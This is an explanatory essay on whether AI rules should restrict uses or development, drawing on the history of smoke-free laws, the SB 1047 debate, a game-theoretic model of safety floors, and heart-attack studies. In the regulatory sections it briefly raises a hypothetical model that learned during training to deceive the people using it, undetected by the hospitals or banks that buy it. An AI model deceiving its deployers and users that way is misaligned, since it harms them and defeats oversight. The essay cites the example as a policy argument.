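# Restricting where AI may be used instead of restricting its development: evidence from smoke-free laws and from AI rules so far

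## Two ways to restrict a technology, and how smoking came to be restricted by place

A government can limit the harm from a technology by restricting the people who make it or the people who use it. Smoke-free laws restrict use. Companies may still make and sell cigarettes, but people may not smoke them in offices, on planes or, in many countries, in bars. Lawmakers face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). They can limit which AI models companies build and release, or they can leave the models alone and keep them out of particular places and tasks, such as exam rooms, therapists' offices, police work and hiring. Nobody yet knows how far limits on use can replace limits on development, but tobacco provides decades of evidence on what limits on use achieve.

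### Development restrictions and use restrictions

A development restriction is a rule on building, training or releasing an AI model, regardless of how the model is later used. Examples would include a legal cap on the computing power a company may use to train a single model and a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

In tobacco, the nearest equivalents are rules on making cigarettes, which governments have seldom tried. Fifteen US states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes in the first two decades of the twentieth century, according to the US Surgeon General's review *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). Americans still smoked more and more until the early 1960s, when consumption peaked at about 4,400 cigarettes a year per adult. A century after the state bans, New Zealand's government planned to cut the nicotine in cigarettes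 enough that they would no longer be addictive. *Smoking denormalization and tobacco endgames* (Hoek, Edwards and Waa, 2022) supported the plan.

A use restriction limits what people may do with a model, where they may use it, or who may use it, without changing the model itself. Many use restrictions are setting-based rules, which apply in a place or institution, such as a classroom, a clinic or a police force. Examples include a ban on smoking in restaurants and a school's ban on chatbots during exams. The European Union's AI Act contains several setting-based rules, alongside duties on developers.

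Under norm-based control, people do less of something because others disapprove of it, whether or not a law forbids it. Hoek and colleagues mention smokers who go outside their own homes to smoke alone, because people expect a home with children to be smoke-free. An illustrator who avoids image generators for fear of what other illustrators would think is under similar pressure. Tobacco campaigners turned this pressure into a strategy called denormalization, which aims to make smoking seem abnormal and unacceptable. Laws can support this strategy. According to the American Cancer Society's *Smokefree Air Laws*, smoke-free places make smoking seem less acceptable, which can discourage young people from starting.

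### From training to use

The rules that can apply to an AI model change as it moves from the developer, the company that builds it, to the people who use it. During training, the developer's computers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts text, images or code well. Further training shapes how it responds to instructions. Nobody is using the model at this stage, so only a development restriction can apply.

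The next stage is often internal deployment, in which the developer uses its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write software, run experiments or help build its successor. A use restriction could in theory cover this stage, since a laboratory is a workplace, but a rule for classrooms or clinics does not.

The developer may then release the model. Often the model stays on the developer's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can download and run them. The developer cannot recall those copies. Release is therefore the last good opportunity to apply a development restriction.

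After a model is released, the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or an employer sorting job applications, is called the deployer. Setting-based rules bind the deployer and the people who work or study there. Social disapproval also acts at this stage, on individuals as well as organisations. Many of these models are general-purpose, meaning they can do many kinds of task, and companies adapt them to particular uses after training. The same model may draft a pupil's essay and a therapist's notes. A classroom ban affects only the essay, whereas a limit on training affects every use, good or bad.

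Tobacco has a simpler supply chain than AI, from factory to shop to smoker, and a cigarette does its damage only when somebody lights it. An AI model can have significant effects before it leaves the company that built it.

### How smoke-free laws came about

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. At the time 40% of Americans were regular smokers, and they smoked in hospitals, in restaurants, on planes and at medical conferences. The historian Sarah Milov told Marketplace, an American business news programme, that smoking rates dipped after the report but had recovered by the following year. The US National Library of Medicine's *Secondary Smoking, Individual Rights, and Public Space* suggests that regulation also lagged, partly because Americans saw smoking as a private risk. In their view, a smoker who ignored the warnings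 harmed nobody else, so the government had no business stopping him.

Milov places the turning point at when nonsmokers began to claim rights of their own. In 1970 Clara Gouin, a mother in Maryland, and her friends started the Group Against Smoking Pollution (GASP). They decided to remove the ashtrays from their homes, which at the time made them look like bad hostesses. Within a year they had sent more than 500 kits to new chapters. This norm-based control came before most smoking laws.

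The first laws were state and local. Arizona restricted smoking in several public places in 1973, Connecticut restricted it in restaurants in 1974, and Minnesota passed a statewide law in 1975, according to a list of milestones that the Surgeon General published in 2006. Bills in Congress kept failing. Milov told Marketplace that the tobacco industry had the backing of much of the federal government but found it harder to block town and city councils. In a passage from her book *The Cigarette* that appears in Bunk's *Nonsmokers, Unite!*, Milov writes that anti-smoking activists rarely considered that the restrictions would hit poor people and racial minorities hardest, since they relied more on public facilities.

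A New Jersey court ruled on the workplace claim in 1976. Donna Shimp, an office worker at the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, was so allergic to smoke that she had tried wearing a gas mask at work. The company had installed an exhaust fan, but her colleagues complained of the draught and nobody kept it running. In *Shimp v. New Jersey Bell Telephone Co*, Judge Gruccio (1976) ordered the company to forbid smoking in the work area. He wrote that the right to risk one's own health did not include "the right to jeopardize the health of those who must remain around" the smoker to do their jobs. Employees could still smoke during their breaks, and the judge suggested they use the lunchroom.

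Judge Gruccio had to distinguish Shimp's case from an older one, which a factory worker had lost after breathing cellulose dust. Gruccio reasoned that nobody can pulverise cellulose without making dust, so a worker who takes that job accepts the dust as one of its ordinary risks. A telephone company does not need tobacco smoke to do business, so Shimp had not accepted the smoke by choosing to work as a secretary. That argument would be harder to make about AI, because employers bring it into the office to do some of the work.

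The court called the evidence "clear and overwhelming". It was strong on allergy and irritation, but there was still little evidence that secondhand smoke, the tobacco smoke that people breathe in when they are not smoking themselves, causes cancer. The Surgeon General's 2006 report with the list of milestones, *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke*, traces how the evidence built up. In 1972 the case against secondhand smoke rested largely on discomfort and on carbon monoxide in enclosed spaces. Ten years later there were three epidemiological studies of lung cancer, which the Surgeon General of the day judged insufficient to show that secondhand smoke causes the disease. But measurement was improving, and by 1984 researchers had substantial data on cotinine, a product of nicotine in the body. They can measure it in saliva, blood or urine, so they no longer have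 to rely on what nonsmokers remember about the smoke around them.

In 1986 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers. Of the 13 studies then available, 11 found a positive relationship, and six of those results were statistically significant, according to the CDC's summary, *1986 Surgeon General's Report*. Koop's report also found that separating smokers and nonsmokers within the same room reduced exposure but did not end it, which weakened the case for no-smoking sections. Arizona, Minnesota and the New Jersey court had all acted at least ten years earlier, so activists and lawmakers did not need proof of cancer to start restricting smoking. The proof seems to have mattered more for how far the restrictions went. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of two hours or less in 1987 and on all domestic flights two years later.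 By the mid-1990s, more than 500 local communities and 40 states had set up smoking areas or banned smoking in public spaces, according to the National Library of Medicine.

On 29 March 2004, Ireland became the first country to forbid smoking in all workplaces, bars and restaurants, with fines of €3,000. Since then, 74 countries have followed, according to the Irish health service's *20 years since Ireland banned smoking indoors with 800,000 fewer smokers today* (HSE, 2024). Researchers call a law comprehensive if it covers all indoor workplaces, restaurants and bars, as Ireland's does, and partial if it exempts some of them. The American Cancer Society reports that comprehensive laws cover 62.8% of the United States population.

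By the time of the Irish ban, countries had also adopted a treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, but it did not enter into force until February 2005. Article 8 (WHO, 2003) requires member countries to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport, and in other public places "as appropriate". The convention had 183 parties as of March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026).

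WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2017) explain how to put Article 8 into practice. They reject ventilation, designated smoking rooms and voluntary policies as ineffective. They give the main duty to whoever runs the premises, who should post signs, remove the ashtrays, ask smokers to stop and, if that fails, refuse to serve them or call the authorities. Existing inspectors can check compliance, and after an early period of official enforcement, the public does most of the enforcing. The guidelines define "indoor" as any space with a roof or at least one wall. For private homes, they recommend public education because a law may not be feasible or appropriate there.

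### Still legal to make and sell

None of these laws stopped anyone from making cigarettes, and adults could still buy them almost anywhere. In *Controlling tobacco supply and the endgame*, the tobacco-control researcher Chapman describes Australian barbers who keep a few packs next to the hair products. By contrast, a pharmacist needs a degree to dispense medicines, and many customers need a prescription to buy them. Chapman's explanation is that cigarettes had been on mass sale for 40 or 50 years before anyone fully understood the danger, and governments did not treat them as they would have treated a new product. The treaty has a separate part on supply, but it aims only to stop smuggling and sales to minors and to help tobacco growers find other work.

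The legal argument also favored restricting smoking by place. In his preface to the 1986 report, Koop left the decision to smoke to the smoker and objected only when the smoke reached other people. Harm to others is a good reason to ban smoking in an office, but a much weaker reason to stop an adult from smoking alone in a field, and a still weaker reason to close cigarette factories.

Two countries have recently gone further with generational sales bans, which permanently bar sales to everyone born after a certain date. The Maldives began enforcing one on 1 November 2025. It forbids shops to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2007 and forbids those people to buy or use it, according to VnExpress' *Maldives begins 'generational ban' on smoking* (2025), so it is partly a limit on use. The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. It will be illegal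 to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to *Creating a smokefree generation* from RCPCH, the British college of paediatricians. The changes start to take effect in January 2027, and the Act also lets ministers extend smoke-free rules to playgrounds, schools and hospitals after consultation, according to NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*. New Zealand passed a generational ban earlier but repealed it, according to Down To Earth's *Maldives becomes first country to impose generational ban on tobacco* (2025).

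These bans limit retail supply. They act closer to production than a smoke-free law does, but factories keep operating, so the bans are still some way from a restriction on development.

### Why the comparison with AI is tempting

More than a billion people already use AI. In 1964, a government that wanted to act against smoking also faced a popular product, a large industry and users who did not want to give it up. Smoke-free laws restricted smoking without banning cigarettes, and a single employer or town council could make a start. Similarly, a school or hospital can restrict AI on its own premises without any say over how a company in another country trains its models. In some settings, the argument from harm to others also applies to AI. A job applicant did not choose the software that rejected the application, just as Donna Shimp did not choose to breathe her colleagues' smoke. The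 argument seems weaker for a pupil who has a chatbot write the homework, because the pupil, like a smoker, chose to use the product.

A rule can also change behaviour in places it does not cover, which makes the comparison harder. Smokers who can no longer smoke in the pub may smoke more at home, in front of their children. This is displacement, in which the restricted behaviour moves to a place or actor the rule does not cover. Smokers may instead get used to smoke-free rooms and stop smoking at home as well. This is norm spillover, in which the behaviour also declines in places the rule does not cover. Tobacco researchers call it social diffusion. Either could happen with AI. A pupil barred from using a chatbot in class may use one at home, or may come to see using one at home as cheating too.

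Secondhand smoke also harms people near the smoker, so banning smoking in a room protects everyone in it. AI can harm people far from where it is used. Someone can run an open-weight model on a private computer, and a developer can use an unreleased model internally. Rules for schools, clinics, police forces or hiring cover neither case. The question is therefore how much of the protection offered by a development restriction could come from limits on use, and which risks those limits would not reduce even if everyone obeyed them.

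## Arguments and a formal model: should rules fall on uses or on models?

California nearly enacted a development restriction in 2024, and the fight over it produced many of the published arguments for regulating uses instead. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing for "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to prevent them. The state attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure to comply caused such a harm (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Companies would also have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon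 Valley*, 2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill was milder than it sounded, since it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) makes the argument for regulating uses. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

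Newsom's other main objection was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. If he was right, California needed to cover more models, not switch to regulating uses. The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener added that the veto left the companies building the most powerful AI with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Newsom did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting. He pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law on frontier developers.

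Other opponents of the bill turned Newsom's first complaint into a general case for regulating uses. They argue from four independent premises: that harm depends on context, that nobody can control a model once it has been copied, that rules on building models crush small firms, and that existing law already covers many harmful uses.

### Does the harm lie in the model or in the use?

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares an AI model to a hammer. If somebody hits a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no separate body of law tells manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault adds that the US government did not regulate the design of the protocols behind websites and email, but held people responsible for how they used them. He wrote this for his employer, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial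 interest in how AI is regulated.

Howard (2024), who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, made a similar case in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a personal submission on the bill. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Howard wrote that model creators, like the developers of web browsers and calculators, cannot prevent every harmful use. He wanted governments to regulate AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

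*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) makes a more careful version of this argument. The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen tenants. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the legal drafts may cite cases that do not exist, and the tenant screening may discriminate. These products have little in common except technical properties, such as the model's number of parameters and the computing power used to train it. A law that covers all of them therefore tends to regulate those properties, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of whether a tenant is screened fairly.

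This seems right for ordinary harms, but some dangers may be present wherever a model is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learned to deceive people during training. A hospital or bank that buys it will usually be unable to detect the problem, let alone fix it. The user may even be the victim, and a rule requiring users to behave responsibly does little for someone whose own AI system is defrauding them. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told the Canadian parliament that nobody can list all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so a government is playing "whac-a-mole" if it tries to control the extreme risks one use at a time.

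The hammer comparison also supports Perault's argument less than he suggests, because the manufacturer can be liable if a hidden crack makes the head fly off. Wang and Barocas note that under American product liability law, a company that supplies a component is liable when the component itself is defective. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the worst AI risks are more like an assault with a sound hammer, as in the case of fraud, or an accident with a defective one, as in the case of a deceptive model.

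Wang and Barocas would allow a rule based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: regulating uses would be demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They suggest that AI-assisted biological weapons might qualify. Even there, they look for places to intervene outside the AI industry. A person with a dangerous design still needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for materials and license the researchers who handle them. These controls restrict neither the development nor the use of AI, and they get weaker if AI helps people make a weapon from ingredients that nobody screens.

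### Testing a model before it has a job

SB 1047 relied on developers to assess their models before release. The best technical argument for regulating uses instead concerns whether such assessments can work, which is a separate question from whether the model or the user is to blame.

A developer who builds a program for one task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, trains it on past loans but holds some back to test its predictions. The test has a clear target, it covers the situations in which the program will be used, and another evaluator can repeat it. Wang and Barocas argue that tests of general-purpose models lack all three advantages. A language model learns to predict missing words, but customers will buy it for other tasks. Evaluators therefore give it standard questions on reasoning or language, which often bear little resemblance to those tasks. The deployer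 may then retrain it on new data, write new instructions for it or connect it to other software, any of which can alter its behaviour.

They conclude that testing a model apart from its use cannot adequately uncover concrete harms, because the harm also depends on the users and the institution. A therapy chatbot might give sensible answers in a laboratory and still do damage in a clinic where nobody reads the conversations. An article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that a regulator cannot predict what an AI agent, which uses other software to carry out tasks, will do with a tool that did not exist when the agent was certified. It proposes continuous evaluation in the real world, modelled on how governments oversee driving and medicine.

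This is a good reason not to treat a pre-release test as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to abandon the tests. If evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, they have learned something important even without knowing where the model will be used. They learn less if they find nothing, because a deployer might later elicit the ability. Pre-release tests are therefore better at identifying dangerous models than at confirming that a model is safe, and the lawmakers behind SB 1047 mainly wanted to identify dangerous ones.

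### Copies, and rules that go out of date

People can copy a model at almost no cost. Wang and Barocas point out that a model built in one country can easily move to another with different laws. If a government restricts development at home, its citizens may therefore use models from abroad, though it can still restrict the use of those models in its own schools and clinics.

Development restrictions also depend on technical definitions that go out of date. SB 1047 used training computation as a rough measure of danger. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it spends longer on this step. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many of the leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Regulators could revise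 the threshold, but they would first have to decide what counts as training, including whether to count failed training runs and the computation that another model used to produce the training data.

Companies can also design around a technical definition. Wang and Barocas cite European rules on genetically modified crops, which singled out one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the rules targeted.

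But copying is a problem for use restrictions too. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, five to ten American firms build the most advanced models, whereas anybody may be a user. A regulator can visit ten firms but not everyone who has downloaded a model, and most of those people will be at home rather than in a school or a clinic. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which measures that spread AI to more people can make enforcement harder.

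A development restriction does little once the weights are public. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power. A use restriction can still apply then, but only to users the authorities can find. The ease of copying weights therefore supports Howard's claim that developers cannot control what happens after release, but it is not a reason to leave them alone before release.

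### Who does the paperwork

Perault worries mainly about startups, which he calls "Little Tech". Unlike large companies, they cannot put dozens of lawyers on a complicated statute, so he argues that rules on building models would protect incumbents and leave consumers with fewer products. Howard likewise predicted that if creators were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build general-purpose tools.

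SB 1047 was a poor example of this, because few startups spend $100 million training a single model. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* makes this point and then raises a more serious worry, that the bill might have discouraged large companies such as Meta from publishing their weights. Small firms build products on open-weight models, so a law could hurt them without applying to them. Howard also proposed regulating finished systems rather than the models inside them. In an update to *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), he reported that, according to a California legislative committee, the bill's drafters had meant to define AI that way but had made an error.

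Rules on use can cost far more than rules on development, because far more organisations use AI than build it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, has pressed this objection hardest. He favours punishing people who use AI to break the law, but he observes that many "use-based" regimes instead make organisations file paperwork before anyone has done any harm. Companies write risk assessments on top of their existing legal duties, and the government still has not told them what responsible use of AI would look like.

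Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed bills with the same basic framework. The Texas bill would have required developers, distributors and corporate users, apart from small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan, insurance or schooling. It defined a decision so broadly that it could have covered minor steps. If a company advertised a job on social media, it might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. It might even have needed an assessment for asking a chatbot to help write the job description. A court might have read the bill less literally, but a cautious company lawyer would not have relied on that.

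In an earlier newsletter post, Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball distinguished between rules on models, on uses and on conduct. A conduct rule against fraud applies whether or not the fraudster used AI. He illustrated the difference with the European Union's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. OpenAI had just shown ChatGPT guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. Ball asked why software should not do what any colleague may lawfully do by looking at a face. One answer is that software could watch every employee all day, while a colleague looks only occasionally. The policy analyst Sam Hammond replied that Ball had proved Hammond's own point that rules on use can reach much further than rules on a few large models.

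People who want to "regulate use" may disagree about what that means. Perault mostly wants governments to enforce laws on conduct, while Howard wants rules for particular high-risk sectors, which are use restrictions in the full sense. The worry about small firms favours Perault's version and counts against something like the Texas bill, but it hardly counts against a simple ban. A bar owner can obey a smoke-free law by putting up a sign and removing the ashtrays, without doing an impact assessment.

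### Ten thousand frauds a day

Finally, Perault argues that most of the necessary law already exists. Statutes on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade make no exception for AI. He thinks prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share information, but neither requires a law on how companies build models. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Lawmakers wrote it before algorithms were common in medicine, and it now governs what AI tools may do with patient data.

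Ball agrees with much of this and expects punishment after the fact to remain the main way of dealing with illegal uses of AI. His objection to regulating only uses is the number of cases it could leave to the police. Suppose criminals use one AI system to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have 10,000 cases to investigate, while the system's developer might have no duty to act. Taxpayers would then pay for the clean-up, which Ball calls "fundamentally unjust". The developer could have acted on all the cases at once, by monitoring for suspicious requests or making the model harder to trick, but only while the criminals were using the developer's own service.

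Enforcement after the fact also assumes that the victims will still be alive to compensate, as when a court orders a company to repay a defrauded customer. Because courts cannot reverse a pandemic, Wang and Barocas accept that governments may sometimes have to make a catastrophic harm impossible rather than merely illegal.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest companies instead of models or uses, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Such a law could cover internal deployment and the theft of a company's secrets as well as the models it releases. It would still restrict development, but would not depend on how much computation went into a particular model. The threshold would also exempt the startups Perault discusses, which spend less than that on research.

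### How a weak rule on users can make AI less safe

Rules on users may also change what developers do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), analyses this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. In their model, a weak safety standard that applies only to companies adapting AI for particular uses can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

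There are two firms. The generalist builds a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it for one field, such as medicine. They move in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue from the final product.
3. The generalist decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
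4. The specialist decides how much to add, and the firms share the revenue.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms choose. Call the generalist's level of safety *g* and the final level *s*. Revenue equals *s*, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's costs equal the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

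- generalist: *s*/2 − *g*²
- specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

The case with no regulation can be solved by working backwards from the specialist's decision. Each extra unit of safety earns the specialist half a unit of revenue, and the cost of adding another unit rises steadily. The specialist stops at 0.25, where the extra cost equals the extra revenue. The generalist faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

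Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. Safety then falls to 0.49 from the 0.5 that the firms reach on their own, because the generalist can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49. That costs the specialist 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The generalist also collects 0.245, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

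Without the floor, if the generalist had invested nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the generalist would have earned 0.125. The regulator's floor forced the specialist to make up the shortfall, so the generalist could invest nothing and still earn more than that.

The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but other floors reduce safety more. With these numbers, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than having no floor, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces its safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375 the floor has no effect, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. The table gives the results of Laufer and colleagues' formulas for several rules, with revenue split equally in every case.

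| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

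A strong floor on the specialist does raise safety. If the specialist must reach a safety level of 1, the generalist has to contribute some of the safety investment, because otherwise the specialist would lose money and drop out. But the generalist contributes only just enough to prevent that, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. This hurts many of the small firms that rules on uses are supposed to protect, because they are specialists.

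Splitting the duty works better. When the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final product is twice as safe as it was without regulation, and both firms earn more. The firms could not have achieved this just by promising each other to invest more, because a regulator is needed to make the promise binding. If the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding its usual 0.25 than by keeping its promise, and the generalist would have earned 0.125. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

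So far the revenue split has stayed fixed, but in the full game the firms negotiate it after they know the rule. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit, a floor of 0.49 on the specialist raises the generalist's share from 50% to about 88%. The generalist then invests 0.245, nearly as much as before, but safety still falls to 0.49 and the specialist makes nothing. Laufer and colleagues report that a floor can also backfire in simulations with three other standard models of bargaining. They prove that in the simple game, for any split that gives both firms some revenue, there is a floor that backfires. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the specialist gets a larger share.

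In the fuller version of the model, firms can spend money on improving the product's performance as well as its safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 of these games by computer, varying the floors and the revenue split. Weak floors that fell mainly on the specialist again backfired. When they varied how costly it was to improve safety and performance together, a floor on the specialist alone led the generalist to invest only in performance and leave safety to the specialist. In an example with three specialists in different fields, a floor on the specialists lowered safety in two of the fields. Adding a floor for the generalist prevented this.

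### What the result depends on

Laufer and colleagues offer a proof about an imaginary market, not evidence about real developers. Their most important assumption is that the specialist can make up for any safety work the generalist leaves undone. This may be true of a chatbot that gives careless medical advice, since a health company can add its own checks. It is much less plausible for the deceptive model that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. If specialists could add no safety at all, the generalist would have to meet the safety floor itself to have any customers, and the floor would no longer backfire. But this only works if specialists notice that the model is unsafe, and with a deceptive model they might not.

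The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they did not, unregulated firms would invest nothing in it, and no floor could reduce that investment. A floor therefore risks backfiring mainly where the market already rewards some safety. Hospitals probably pay for safety, but someone looking for a tool to write fake reviews does not.

Everyone in the model also obeys the law, and in the three-specialist example the floor applies to every specialist. A real developer sells to hundreds of industries. If a single state set a weak standard for therapy chatbots, the developer would have little reason to cut its safety work for all its other customers. It seems more likely to do so under a broad law that set weak standards for deployers across the economy and left developers out.

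The formal model also represents safety as a single number, so a biased hiring tool and an AI model that helps to build a weapon differ only in degree. It omits internal deployment, because the generalist earns nothing until a specialist sells a product.

Finally, Laufer and colleagues study minimum standards, not bans. If a school forbids chatbots in exams, a developer has no safety work to leave to the school. Smoke-free laws are also bans, and a bar that obeys one has smoke-free air however manufacturers make their cigarettes. The backfiring effect is a problem for rules that allow AI in a setting only if the deployer makes it safe enough.

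## Hospital and mortality studies of smoke-free laws

Lawmakers wanted smoke-free laws to reduce illness as well as clean the air, and most researchers have looked for that health benefit in heart attacks. Shetty, DeLeire and colleagues (2009), in *Changes in U.S. Hospitalization and Mortality Rates Following Smoking Bans*, explain why heart attacks might fall within a year of a law. Although arteries narrow slowly, the clot that causes a heart attack forms suddenly, and in laboratory tests even small amounts of tobacco smoke produce changes in the body that make a clot more likely. Estimates of the fall in heart attacks range from 40% in one American town to almost nothing across hundreds of American counties.

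### Forty admissions against twenty-four

Helena, Montana, banned smoking in restaurants, bars and other workplaces on 5 June 2002. The law covered about 28,700 people for six months, until a lawsuit suspended it. Sargent, Shepard and Glantz counted the heart attack patients from the town who were admitted to the local hospital (*Reduced incidence of admissions for myocardial infarction associated with public smoking ban*, 2004). The hospital admitted 24 between June and November while the law was in force, 40% fewer than the average of 40 for the same months in the four years before the law and the year after it. An early news report, HealthDay's *Smoking Ban Eased Town's Hearts*, had put the fall at 60%.

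The lawsuit let the researchers see admissions fall and then rise again. Steadily improving medical care would not produce that pattern, and Glantz (2004), in *Effect of public smoking ban in Helena, Montana*, stressed the rebound when he replied to critics. The Institute of Medicine's *Secondhand Smoke Exposure and Cardiovascular Effects* (2010) also counts the rebound as a strength of the study. But nobody measured the smoke in Helena's bars, and the researchers did not know which patients smoked. During the study, the hospital also changed its blood test for heart attacks, although Sargent and his colleagues checked and found that this did not affect their result.

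A fall of 40% is hard to explain by secondhand smoke alone. Most reviews agree, according to Shetty and colleagues, that long-term exposure raises a nonsmoker's risk of a heart attack by 20 to 30%. Even if everyone in Helena had been breathing that much smoke and the law had removed all of it, dividing the risk by 1.3 would cut heart attacks by only 23%. To reach 40%, many smokers would also have had to quit or cut down, or part of the fall would have had to be chance. Pechacek and Babb (2004), in *How acute and reversible are the cardiovascular risks of secondhand smoke*, argued that a meal in a smoky restaurant could bring on a heart attack in a nonsmoker, which makes some fall plausible, but not one this large.

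Chance could explain much of the fall because the counts are so small. When events are rare and independent, the variance of a count, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about equal to the count itself. If 40 and 24 are treated as single counts, the variance of their difference is 40 + 24 = 64 and the standard error is √64 = 8, so the fall of 16 is two standard errors. The published 95% confidence interval, the range of falls reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.3 to 31.7 admissions, which also implies a standard error of about 8.

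If a law had no effect, a town would still have about a 2.3% chance of a fall at least that large. If 300 towns passed laws that had no effect, about seven would see such a fall, and about seven others would see an equally large rise. This calculation is simplified. The figure of 40 is a five-year average, so it is steadier than a single count, which makes chance a less likely explanation for Helena's fall. But a cold winter or a flu epidemic can affect a whole town at once, so real counts vary more than counts of independent events would.

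Admissions in the area around Helena, which had no smoke-free law, rose from an average of 12.4 to 18 in the same six months. Sargent and colleagues rightly treated this 45% increase as statistically insignificant. Such small counts can vary this much by chance, and a single school district that banned an AI tool and then counted some rare harm to its pupils would have the same difficulty.

### Scotland

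Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces in March 2006. A team led by Jill Pell studied nine hospitals that treat more than three million people, so small counts were much less of a problem. The team recorded admissions for acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. Unlike the Helena researchers, they also asked patients whether they smoked and tested their blood for cotinine.

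According to Shetty and colleagues' summary, admissions in Scotland fell by 14% among smokers, 19% among former smokers and 21% among people who had never smoked. In England, which did not yet have a comprehensive law, they fell by 4%. *Legislative smoking bans for reducing harms from secondhand smoke exposure* (Frazer, Callinan and colleagues, 2016) reports that nonsmokers accounted for 67% of the total reduction in Scotland. Nonsmokers benefited most, as would be expected if secondhand smoke had been causing heart attacks.

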